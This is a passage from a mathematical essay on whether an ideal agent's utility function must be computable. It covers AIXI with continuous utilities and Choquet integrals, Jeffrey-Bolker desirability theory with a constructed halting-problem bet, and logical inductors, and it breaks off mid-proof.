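In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask which utility functions can replace rewards in AIXI. They allow utilities on finite histories as well as infinite ones, because an environment may stop producing percepts. They require the utility function to be continuous.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound over all policies. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Because there are also finitely many percepts, infinitely many of those share the same response to each possible first percept, and so on. These shared choices define a single policy, and for any number of steps, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree with it for that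 long. Because the utility function is continuous, policies that agree for long enough have nearly equal expected utility, so this policy attains the bound.

Wyeth and Hutter's example of a failure is essentially the previous section's button with no best day to press it. An agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does, with no discount for delay. Acting later always earns more, so at any given step, infinitely many of the ever better plans wait. An agent that makes this choice at every step never acts and receives 0. If we multiply the reward at step t by 1/2^t, the utility function becomes continuous and the best plan is to act at step 2, for a discounted reward of 1/8.

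An agent with a discontinuous utility function can still have a best policy. With Demski's original button, for example, pressing on the first day is a best policy. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists in every environment. If the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also makes the utility function bounded, which rules out de Blanc's divergent sums.

### Environments that stop

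Some programs on AIXI's list stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Such a set of probabilities is called a semimeasure.

Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter find little reason to think so. A program that stops may just be a hypothesis that has nothing more to predict, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They propose to calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. For a utility function u with no negative values and a semimeasure ν, it is

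∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

The value is the sum, over all levels b, of the probability that ν gives to a utility of at least b. If no probability is missing, this is the ordinary expected utility. If some is missing, it is the lowest expected utility that any way of assigning the missing probability could give.

Suppose that either a red light or a green light is sure to come on. A hypothesis assigns probability 1/2 to the red light, which has utility 8, and 1/4 to the green light, which has utility 4, leaving 1/4 unassigned. The probability that the utility is at least b is 1 for b up to 4, and 1/2 for b above 4 and up to 8, so the integral is 4 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 6. Assigning the missing 1/4 to the green light, the worst case, gives the same answer. If the missing 1/4 is instead the probability of death, with utility 0, the expected utility is 5.

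The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2^t. If the missing probability means death with no further reward, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent takes action 1. The Choquet integral instead assumes the worst rewards the agent considers possible, which are 1 per step here because the environment has no reward of 0. Always taking action 2 then gives at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 at step t with probability 1/2^t. This is worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2. If 0 is among the possible rewards and none is negative, the two calculations agree.

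The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities of histories under a policy are also lower semicomputable, then the policy's expected utility is lower semicomputable. So is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves, provided the environment is lower semicomputable. A program can therefore approximate both values from below.

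This can fail if the missing probability is treated as the chance of death and rewards can be negative. An agent that expects a negative reward at every step does better if the environment ends. As a program finds more ways the environment might continue, its estimate of the agent's expected total reward falls, so the estimate no longer approaches the true value from below.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that interpreting the gaps as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. In his post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the paper as an early conference version without complete proofs, and says he doesn't expect writing down a utility function that is both safe and useful to be easy.

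### How far AIXI lies beyond computation

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. Logicians use such devices to measure how far a problem lies beyond ordinary computation. Leike and Hutter place AIXI on this scale in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), and their 2015 paper does so for an older definition of the agent's expected reward. The table gives the upper limits they prove for a discounted infinite future.

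| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One that knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, older definition | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle, which also answers for programs that use a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

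The two columns differ because of ties. If one action is better than another, precise enough estimates will eventually show it, but if they are equally good, no finite precision can confirm that. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can stop once its estimates are precise enough to pick an action within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter show that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

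The older definition is harder because it counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows the older definition chooses the second action. The newer definition counts every reward the agent receives, so it favours the first.

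No version of AIXI is computable, whatever programming language determines its prior. For some languages, even staying within a certain ε of optimal is at least as hard as the halting problem. Both papers state in their abstracts that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the proof of this for AIXI itself applies only to the older definition and to particular languages. For the newer definition, the papers list only the bound that AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. A limit-computable procedure can solve the halting problem, so this bound does not rule out a limit-computable AIXI.

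The difficulty comes from the agent's beliefs, as the top row of the table shows. An agent that knows its environment can ignore everything after the point where the remaining discounted rewards add up to less than ε/2, and calculate only what comes before it. If the agent has AIXI's beliefs and the same utility function, no program can follow its best policy. Someone who accepts AIXI as an ideal therefore can't reject a specification of value merely because no program can compute what it recommends.

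An uncomputable utility function need not cause further problems. The sums in de Blanc's theorems diverge because utility is unbounded, and the reward of 1 − 1/t has no best policy because utility drops abruptly for an agent that waits forever. The first section's example, in which the first bit decides between Chaitin's constant and zero, is bounded, has no such drop, and is lower semicomputable. It therefore meets the conditions of Wyeth and Hutter's theorem, so a best policy exists, and a program can approach its expected utility from below, as it can with ordinary non-negative rewards.

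This argument persuades only people who accept AIXI as an ideal. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI relies, can serve as one. The method is appealing because it does nearly as well as any possible method of prediction, but if the possible methods are the computable ones, it isn't among them. A defender of computable utility can also accept AIXI and still treat beliefs and values differently. Putnam's argument implies that an agent that can learn every computable pattern must have uncomputable beliefs. There is no similar argument that an agent must have uncomputable preferences, so anyone who wants a theory to allow for them needs a separate reason, such as evidence that people have them.

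## The Jeffrey-Bolker theory: values on propositions, without complete worlds

Every utility function so far has taken a complete world or a complete history as its input. In the theory that Demski recommends, an agent instead values propositions, which need not describe a complete world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised this theory, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms in the 1960s. A proposition's value, called its desirability, measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that it was true.

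Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, motivates the theory with an example from Leonard Savage, whose rival theory starts from outcomes that have value in their own right. Savage counted "a refreshing swim with friends" as an outcome. But the value of a swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely she is to drown, and so on. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes. Jeffrey's theory can do without them, because it gives a desirability to propositions at every level of detail and only requires the levels to agree:

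V(E) = [V(E and A)P(E and A) + V(E and not A)P(E and not A)] / P(E)

Here V is desirability and P is probability. Suppose someone thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of swimming today. She gives probability 0.05 to a swim with cramp, which has desirability −20, and probability 0.45 to a swim without cramp, which has desirability 10. The desirability of a swim is the probability-weighted average of the two, (−20 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.45)/0.5 = 7. The −20 is also an average. If one such cramp in a hundred ends in drowning, with desirability −1,010, and the others have desirability −10, the average is 0.01 × (−1,010) + 0.99 × (−10) = −20.

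### The axioms

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so the agent can negate any proposition and join any two with "and" or "or". Broome thinks of a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski stresses that the axioms don't require this interpretation, because they involve only propositions and the relations between them.

Bolker makes two further assumptions about the algebra. It is complete, so it contains the disjunction ("A or B or C or …") of any collection of mutually exclusive propositions, even an infinite one. It is also atomless, which means that every proposition except the contradiction has a more specific one that is not a contradiction, so no proposition describes exactly one world. Demski notes that Jeffrey doesn't seem committed to the algebra being atomless.

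The agent ranks all propositions except the contradiction. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must satisfy two more axioms. The averaging axiom applies to propositions A and B that exclude each other. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, then "A or B" ranks equally with both.

The impartiality axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive propositions. A and B both have desirability 4, and C has desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability (0.8 + 2)/0.4 = 7. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability (1.2 + 2)/0.5 = 6.4. The agent would be indifferent between the two disjunctions only if A and B were equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every C that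 excludes A and B and is not exactly as desirable as they are. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the axiom makes sense only to someone who already accepts the averaging of utilities that it is supposed to justify, but he points out that one of Savage's postulates has the same defect.

These axioms require less of the agent than Savage's or von Neumann and Morgenstern's do. In those theories, an agent must rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, such as fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads, even though a coin toss can't cause fine weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent never has to imagine such gambles, because propositions keep their actual probabilities when the agent combines them.

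### What the preferences determine

Bolker proved that if the preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability measure P and a second measure ν, which can take negative values, such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when ν(A)/P(A) is greater than ν(B)/P(B). The ratio ν(A)/P(A) is the desirability of A. Both measures add up over mutually exclusive propositions, which yields the formula for V(E) above. Every proposition except the contradiction has positive probability. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as A, which would violate the averaging axiom when the agent prefers A to B.

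The preferences don't fix the two measures completely. If we set the desirability of a tautology to 0, we can replace P by P + cν and V by aV/(1 + cV) without changing any preference, for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + cV positive everywhere. For example, suppose sun and rain each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities 1 and −1, and that no proposition's desirability lies outside that range. With a = 1 and c = 1/2, sun has probability 3/4 and desirability 2/3, while rain has probability 1/4 and desirability −2. So we can't tell from the agent's preferences whether it thinks sun is 50 or 75 per cent likely. The preferences fix the probabilities only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

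This freedom also affects boundedness, which matters for AIXI because of de Blanc's theorems. If desirabilities come arbitrarily close to −1 but never reach it, choosing c = 1 turns V into V/(1 + V), which has no lower bound. The same preferences therefore have both a bounded and an unbounded description, and Broome concludes that unboundedness need not mean that anything is extremely good or bad. The theory allows unbounded desirabilities because nobody can build a St Petersburg gamble without choosing its probabilities artificially.

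### A bet that a computation settles

Bolker's theorem doesn't settle whether the desirabilities are computable. In the comments on his post, Demski suggested that an agent's desirabilities could be computable even if no computable utility function on worlds produces them, though he said he had not shown this in detail. His button example is one such case. But it doesn't satisfy Bolker's axioms, because the agent assigns probability 1/2 to a single record, the one in which the button is never pressed, and the axioms don't allow a proposition that can't be made more specific.

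The following example, constructed here, contains no such record. A world is an infinite sequence of bits, each set by a fair coin flip. We number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a world that begins with k zeros followed by a 1 corresponds to program k. If program k halts at step m, the world's utility is +1 when the m-th bit after that first 1 is 1, and −1 when it is 0. If the program never halts, the utility is 0. The all-zeros world, which has probability zero, corresponds to no program, and we give it utility 0 too. In effect, the agent holds an even bet that a coin flip will settle when the program halts.

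The expected utility given any finite beginning of a world is easy to compute. If the beginning contains only zeros, the bit that settles the bet is still to come, so the expected utility is 0. If the beginning consists of k zeros, a one and j further bits, we run program k for j steps. If it halts, we have already read the bit that settles the bet, so we know the utility. If it doesn't, either it will halt later and the bet is still even, or it will never halt and the utility is 0. The expected utility is 0 in both cases, so we don't need to know which is true. The table shows the case where program 2 halts at step 3.

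| Bits read so far | State of the bet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | No program named yet | 0 |
| 001 | The world names program 2 | 0 |
| 00101 | Program 2 is still running after two steps | 0 |
| 001011 | Program 2 has halted, and the bet is won | 1 |
| 001010 | Program 2 has halted, and the bet is lost | −1 |

Any proposition about finitely many bits is a disjunction of such beginnings, so a program can compute its desirability as a weighted average.

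Evaluating a complete world is much harder. Take the world consisting of k zeros followed by ones forever, and let its utility be 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program that computed this utility to within 1/3 for every k would print at least 2/3 when program k halts and at most 1/3 when it doesn't. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The agent might not care about a few exceptional worlds, so we should also ask whether some computable function agrees with the utility on a set of worlds with probability 1. Suppose a program F computed such a function. We could find out whether program k halts by trying F on every finite string that begins with k zeros and a one, until F prints an estimate to within 1/3 after reading only bits from that string. The string has positive probability, so F must be right about some world that begins with it. The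 estimate is therefore at least 2/3 from zero if program k halts, and at most 1/3 from zero if it doesn't. This would again solve the halting problem, so F cannot exist. By contrast, the beacon's utility function in the first section equalled 1 on almost all worlds, so the agent could have replaced it with a constant.

Demski's conjecture is therefore true for propositions about finitely many bits. Rescaling the preferences in the way Bolker's theorem permits doesn't make the utility function computable, because the three utilities remain distinct and a precise enough estimate still distinguishes them. The utility function jumps at the string of zeros, because worlds that begin with very many zeros can still be worth 1 or −1, but the example doesn't depend on this jump. Dividing every payoff by k + 1 makes the function continuous, so Kosoy's complaint about missing best policies doesn't apply,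 but the function is still uncomputable on almost all worlds.

However, the example works only because gains and losses cancel exactly. If we change the loss from −1 to −1/2, a bet that will eventually be settled is worth 1/4 and a bet that will never be settled is worth 0. We could then tell from the expected utility after k zeros and a one whether program k halts, so no program can compute it for every k. Kosoy asked how often an uncomputable utility function has computable expectations, and an example that depends on exact cancellation gives no reason to think this happens often.

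### Estimates that converge without warning

An agent that reads a world bit by bit can update its expected utility after each bit, and the estimates converge to the true utility in every world. If program k halts at step m, the estimate is 0 until the agent has read k + 1 + m bits and correct from then on. If the program never halts, the estimate is correct from the start.

The agent can't compute from k how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for each k, a number of bits after which the estimate is sure to be within 1/3 of the utility. We could then run program k for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would, because a later halt would move the estimate from 0 to 1 or −1. We could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

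Lévy's upward theorem gives a general form of this convergence. If a quantity's expected absolute value is finite and the evidence eventually settles the quantity, its conditional expectations converge to its true value with probability 1 as evidence accumulates. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) study when the rate of convergence is computable. They consider non-negative quantities that a program can approach from below. If the quantity's average is also a computable number, then in almost every world some program that reads the world can compute how much evidence is enough for any given precision. It is not known whether, under fair coin flips, a program could typically do this without reading the world.

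If the average is finite but need not be computable, the guarantee fails. Huttegger and colleagues construct a setting in which every world that is random in a certain strict sense has some quantity whose estimates converge at no computable rate. They prove this with the halting problem, and compare it to the use of computability in Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The coin-flip bet is less troublesome in that its estimate changes at most once in any single world. Some finite number of bits is therefore enough in each world, but no program can find that number for every world.

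### How hard it is to recover the utility function

Mathematicians have studied the step from desirabilities to utilities as the problem of finding a density. Multiplying the desirability of each proposition by its probability gives a measure ν. A utility function on worlds is a density of ν relative to P, meaning a function whose integral with respect to P over the worlds in E is ν(E), for every proposition E. The Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a density exists if both measures are finite and countably additive and ν is zero on every proposition with probability zero.

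In *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (2011), Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch show that no program can, in general, compute the density from the two measures. This holds even if the program only has to produce approximations whose average error is as small as requested, which allows large errors on a small set of worlds.

Hoyrup and colleagues also measure exactly how hard it is to compute the density. They compare it with the work of a device that receives an endless list of whole numbers, in any order, and reports for every whole number whether it appears in the list. No ordinary program can do this, because it could then solve the halting problem. They prove that one use of this device is enough to compute the density, and they construct a case in which one use of a density-finding device is enough to check the list. The two tasks are therefore equally hard. Earlier work by Vasco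 Brattka showed that checking the list is as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence whose rate of convergence is unknown. In the first section's terms, the utility function is limit-computable from the desirabilities, up to small average errors, and nothing stronger holds in general.

Their construction is essentially the coin-flip bet. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into the pieces from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on, which correspond to worlds with no 0s, one 0, two 0s and so on before the first 1. If the number n appears in the list, the density on piece n alternates between 1 and 0, and the later n appears, the finer the alternation. If n never appears, the density is 1/2 throughout the piece. If the list contains the programs that halt, the measure is computable but its density is not. The mathematics behind Demski's conjecture was therefore available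 nine years before his post.

The paper also describes a condition under which the density is computable. One proof of the Radon-Nikodym theorem treats functions on worlds as points in a space with lengths and angles, and a program can compute the density if it is also given the density's length in that space. For the coin-flip bet, the square of this length is the expected squared utility, which is the probability H that the world names a program that halts. H is uncomputable for the same reason as Chaitin's constant. As in the work of Huttegger and colleagues and in the two versions of the button, the calculation becomes possible when the agent knows a total and can tell how much of it is still missing.

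### Agents that can compare complete worlds

The situation changes if the agent also has computable preferences between complete worlds. Lopez-Wild proves a computable version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The outcomes can be the points of any computable Polish space, such as the real line or the set of infinite bit strings. In such a space, a program can list simple points that come arbitrarily close to every point, and can compute the distances between the listed points. The agent's ranking of all probability distributions over the outcomes satisfies the usual axioms. It is complete and transitive, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions never reverses a preference, and no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another.

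Lopez-Wild also assumes that the preferences are continuous and computable. Given any simple gamble, which has finitely many simple outcomes with rational probabilities, one program can list the strictly better gambles and another can list the strictly worse ones. (The programs list regions of gambles, because there are too many gambles to list individually.) Lopez-Wild shows that the agent then maximises the expectation of a computable, continuous utility function. The proof assigns the values 0 and 1 to two simple gambles and compares other gambles with mixtures of the two, which determines each value to any desired precision. The proof thus shows how an observer who can consult the agent's preferences could compute a utility function, while the classical theorem states only that one exists.

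Lopez-Wild also gives a partial converse. A computable utility function yields computable preferences if the outcome space is computably compact, which means that whenever an endless list of regions covers the space, a program can find a finite part of the list that also covers it. The space of infinite bit strings has this property. Whether the converse holds without computable compactness is an open question, and Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version of Savage's theorem to future work.

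This theorem doesn't conflict with the coin-flip bet, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent must also rank gambles that are certain to produce one particular world. If the holder of the bet had to rank these too, we could compare them with a gamble worth exactly 1/2, such as an even chance between a world worth 1 and a world worth 0. The world with k zeros followed by ones is better than this gamble if program k halts, and worse if it doesn't. If one program listed everything better than the gamble and another listed everything worse, we could solve the halting problem by waiting to see which list the world appeared on.

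An agent's utility function is computable if its preferences between all gambles are computable, including gambles that yield one complete world for certain. But the utility function may be uncomputable if the agent has computable preferences only between propositions about finitely many bits. Anyone who holds that utility must be computable therefore has to explain why an agent should be able to compare complete worlds, which no real agent will ever have to choose between.

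### A stake that disappears

Demski adds that Jeffrey's theory doesn't require countable additivity, the rule about infinite sums of probabilities that he blamed for difficulties like the button's. That is true of the formula for V(E), which splits a proposition into two parts at a time. But Bolker's axioms imply that both of his measures are countably additive, because his algebra contains infinite disjunctions and the continuity axiom ties their ranking to that of the finite disjunctions that approach them.

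Dropping the rule has a drawback, as another constructed example shows. A gambler starts with 1 unit of utility and bets everything she has, double or nothing, on every flip of a fair coin. After n straight wins she holds 2ⁿ units, and after any loss she holds nothing forever. Let the desirability of each record of flips be the amount she holds at that point. These values are easy to compute, and they satisfy the averaging formula, because half of 2ⁿ⁺¹ plus half of 0 is 2ⁿ. The desirability before the first flip is therefore 1, even though she eventually loses everything with probability 1.

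No utility function on worlds produces these desirabilities. Such a function would have to average 0 over the worlds in which her first loss comes on flip 1, 0 over those in which it comes on flip 2, and so on. Together these worlds have probability 1, so by countable additivity the expected utility at the start would be 0, not 1. An agent with these values would pay 0.9 units for the gambler's position and almost certainly get nothing back.

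### Worlds rebuilt from propositions

Participants in the discussion pointed out that worlds can still be defined from the theory's propositions. An ultrafilter is a consistent set of propositions that contains the consequences of its members and, for every proposition A, either A or "not A". It settles every question and so amounts to a world. If each proposition concerns finitely many bits, the ultrafilters correspond exactly to the infinite strings. Ultrafilters also exist in Bolker's complete algebra, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct one. One commenter suggested instead that worlds are the most specific propositions in the algebra's completion, but the standard completion of an atomless algebra is also atomless, so it has no most specific propositions.

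We can often rebuild a utility function as well. If the desirabilities are bounded, then with probability 1 the desirabilities of a world's longer and longer beginnings converge, and we can define the world's utility as the limit. The desirability of any proposition about finitely many bits then equals the average utility of the worlds where it is true. The gambler's desirabilities are unbounded, and the same procedure gives almost every world a utility of 0.

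Dropping complete worlds therefore makes little difference to which bounded preferences are possible. Demski accepts that the two approaches may describe the same minds in the abstract, and claims only that the proposition-based approach allows more minds that a program could implement. The coin-flip bet supports this claim, because its utility function is easy to reconstruct as a limit but impossible to compute.

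The advantage depends on which propositions the agent can express, and Kosoy objects that the theory doesn't specify them. She thinks a complete account would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The coin-flip bet shows why the language matters. Every proposition about finitely many bits has a computable desirability, but the proposition "I will never lose this bet" does not. It is true if the bet is won or never settled. A win has probability H/2 and utility 1, and a bet that is never settled has probability 1 − H and utility 0, so the desirability is H/(2 − H). No program can compute this number, because H could be calculated from it. People easily talk about what will never happen, so an agent with their vocabulary would soon encounter desirabilities that it cannot compute. Demski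 hopes that logical induction, in which a program keeps revising its estimates of such quantities, can fill this gap, but Kosoy is unconvinced.

### Judging outcomes, choosing acts and changing one's mind

One commenter thought the theory misdescribes how people deliberate. When he considers an act, he first asks what is likely to happen and then how good that would be, roughly as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's calculation. Another participant looked for these two steps in his own thinking while choosing between a video game, some work and the piano, and didn't find them. When an option became less attractive, it was because he now pictured a different event, such as a friend looking bored, not because he valued the same event differently.

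Demski replied that an outcome in Savage's sense must include everything the person cares about, which makes it very hard to imagine. Savage himself applied his theory to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break another egg into an omelette. But then a theorist must explain how people enlarge a small world that leaves out something important, and how their various small worlds fit together. Demski thinks the resulting theory would look much like Jeffrey's. The commenter answered that people don't need to picture every outcome, just as they don't need to picture every number to understand a bell curve.

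Introspection is weak evidence for either side, and Jeffrey's formula allows the two-step method. The swimmer used that method when she multiplied the desirability of cramp by its probability. The theory only removes the requirement that she eventually reach outcomes whose value no longer depends on any probability.

A better-known objection is that desirability can be a poor guide to action. Broome describes a dilemma in which someone and her twin each choose to be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If the twins think so alike that they choose the same way 90 per cent of the time, being nice has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and being nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her choice has no effect on her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets more by being nasty. Most people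 therefore think a self-interested person should be nasty.

Broome replies that the objection counts against Jeffrey's theory as an account of decision but not as an account of value. It would be good news for the agent to learn that she was going to be nice, because her twin would probably be nice too. That defence is enough here, because whether preferences must be a computable function of worlds is a question about what an agent values. Demski adds that James Joyce, a leading defender of the causal decision theory behind this objection, also favours Jeffrey's framework.

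The theory also seems to tie the agent to a single set of probabilities. The same commenter argued that a desirability makes sense only relative to a fixed prior, which the agent updates by learning that propositions are true. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent, by contrast, can compare any two probability distributions. Demski answers that Bolker derives the probabilities from the preferences rather than assuming them, and that ranking propositions the agent regards as real possibilities is less demanding than ranking every conceivable distribution.

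This answers the complaint about what the theory presupposes, but the commenter also pointed out that people change their probabilities by thinking, without observing anything new. For example, someone might work out that a program will halt. Bolker's axioms describe preferences that are already fully consistent, and they include no step at which someone could make such a discovery.

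## Logical inductors: probabilities that approach a limit

We can know which program a computer is running, and on what input, and still be unsure of the output because we haven't had time to work it out. For example, the program might report whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. Like Bolker's axioms, the ordinary laws of probability don't allow for it. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact even, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who obeys the laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

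An agent can avoid the problem by acting only on what it has proved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If FairBot has limited time to search for a proof and doesn't find one, it treats a statement that is almost certainly true the same as one with no evidence for it. Logical induction instead gives every statement a probability and keeps revising it.

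### Theorems, prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues start with a deductive process, a program that releases theorems day by day and never withdraws one. For Peano arithmetic, the program could release on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees these theorems and tries to predict the later ones.

Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 expresses a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices with its opponents, called traders, which are programs that place orders every day. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

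An order may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. The paradoxical sentence χ, "the price of this sentence is below 0.5", shows why. A share of χ is worth 1 if its price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A trader that could buy at any price below 0.5 and sell at any other would profit whatever the price. A continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

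Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every possible world. A world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds still possible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader exploits.

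Suppose the price of a sentence stays at 0.4 and a trader buys one share a day. If nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence, the trader's possible losses grow by 0.4 a day without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market. But if a proof appears on day 1,000, the trader has risked only about 400 units by then. The sentence is now true in every remaining world, so each further share brings a sure gain of 0.6. The trader's possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep the price of a theorem at 0.4 forever.

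*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why shares are valued in worlds. If shares paid only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable. A share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute would be worth nothing, and so would a share in its negation. Under the rule of Garrabrant and colleagues, the two shares are together worth 1 in every world, so the sum of their prices must approach 1.

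### How the algorithm finds its prices

Suppose a market has one sentence and one trader, which orders 0.7 − p shares at price p. The algorithm sets the price at 0.7, where the trader orders nothing. If a second trader with three times the influence orders 3(0.3 − p) shares, the orders add up to 1.6 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 0.4. The first trader then buys 0.3 shares from the second, so the algorithm risks nothing.

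If the traders together would still buy at a price of 1, the algorithm sets the price to 1, where no buyer can gain. If they would still sell at a price of 0, it sets the price to 0. With many sentences, suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a set such as a solid cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. These prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for rational prices at which the traders together can gain at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, whichever world is real, and therefore at most 1 over all days.

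This method defeats one combined trader, but the algorithm has to defeat every efficient trader separately. In a simple total, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. So the algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than that. It then combines the traders into what Garrabrant and colleagues call a "supertrader". It adds more traders each day and gives later ones so little weight that the total possible loss stays finite. If one trader had unlimited gains, the supertrader would have them too. But the supertrader can gain at most 1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

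Each day's prices are therefore computable. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the algorithm wastes its resources and is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They list 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

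### Prices that settle

The price of every sentence converges. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the argument. Suppose a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.4 and sell it when the price next passed 0.6, never holding more than one. It would earn at least 0.2 each round and could never lose more than 0.4, so it would exploit the market. The price therefore can't swing like this forever. The same argument works for any two levels, however close, so the price must approach a limit. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader phases in its purchases as the price approaches the level.) The trader profits by resale, so the argument doesn't require anyone to find out whether the sentence is true.

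The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, a property called limit coherence. If the prices of a sentence and its negation settled at a total of 0.9, a trader could buy one of each every day for about 0.9 and hold a pair worth 1 in every world. Similar trades enforce the other laws. In the limit, the prices form a probability distribution over the complete and consistent extensions of the theory, each of which proves or disproves every sentence. These extensions are complete worlds, which Jeffrey's theory did not need, but the reasoner never has to describe one.

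A third result, non-dogmatism, is that a sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the theory doesn't refute it and below 1 if the theory doesn't prove it. If the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would spend less than 1 in total while its number of shares grew without limit. Some world in which the sentence is true always remains possible, and in that world the value of the shares would also grow without limit.

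These three theorems describe only the limit, so a reasoner could satisfy them and still assign foolish probabilities until the proofs arrived. For example, it could give probability 1 both to "this program prints 0" and to "this program prints 1" until the program finished. The timeliness results rule out persistent mistakes of this kind. Suppose an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, one a day. Then the probability that a logical inductor gives the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1 as n increases, and that theorem's probability stays close to 1 on later days, even if its proof appears only after 2ⁿ days or much longer.

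A trader enforces this too. If the day's new sentence cost less than 0.9 on infinitely many days, the trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and repeat. Each purchase would gain at least 0.1, and the trader would never have more than 0.9 at risk. When there is no pattern to find, the prices come to match frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts distant digits of pi, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 per cent.

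Garrabrant and colleagues say that the guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

### Why no program can compute the limit

If the theory is Peano arithmetic, no program can compute the limiting prices to arbitrary precision. If one could, we could use it to build a complete extension of arithmetic, one sentence at a time.

The program goes through a list of all sentences in order and keeps a conjunction S of the ones accepted so far, which always has a positive limiting price. If φ is the next sentence, then by coherence the limiting prices of "S and φ" and "S and not φ" add up to that of S, so at least one of them is positive. The program calculates both with increasing precision until one is clearly above 0, then accepts φ or its negation to match. This step always ends, even if both prices are positive and the program finds the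 smaller one to be above 0 first.

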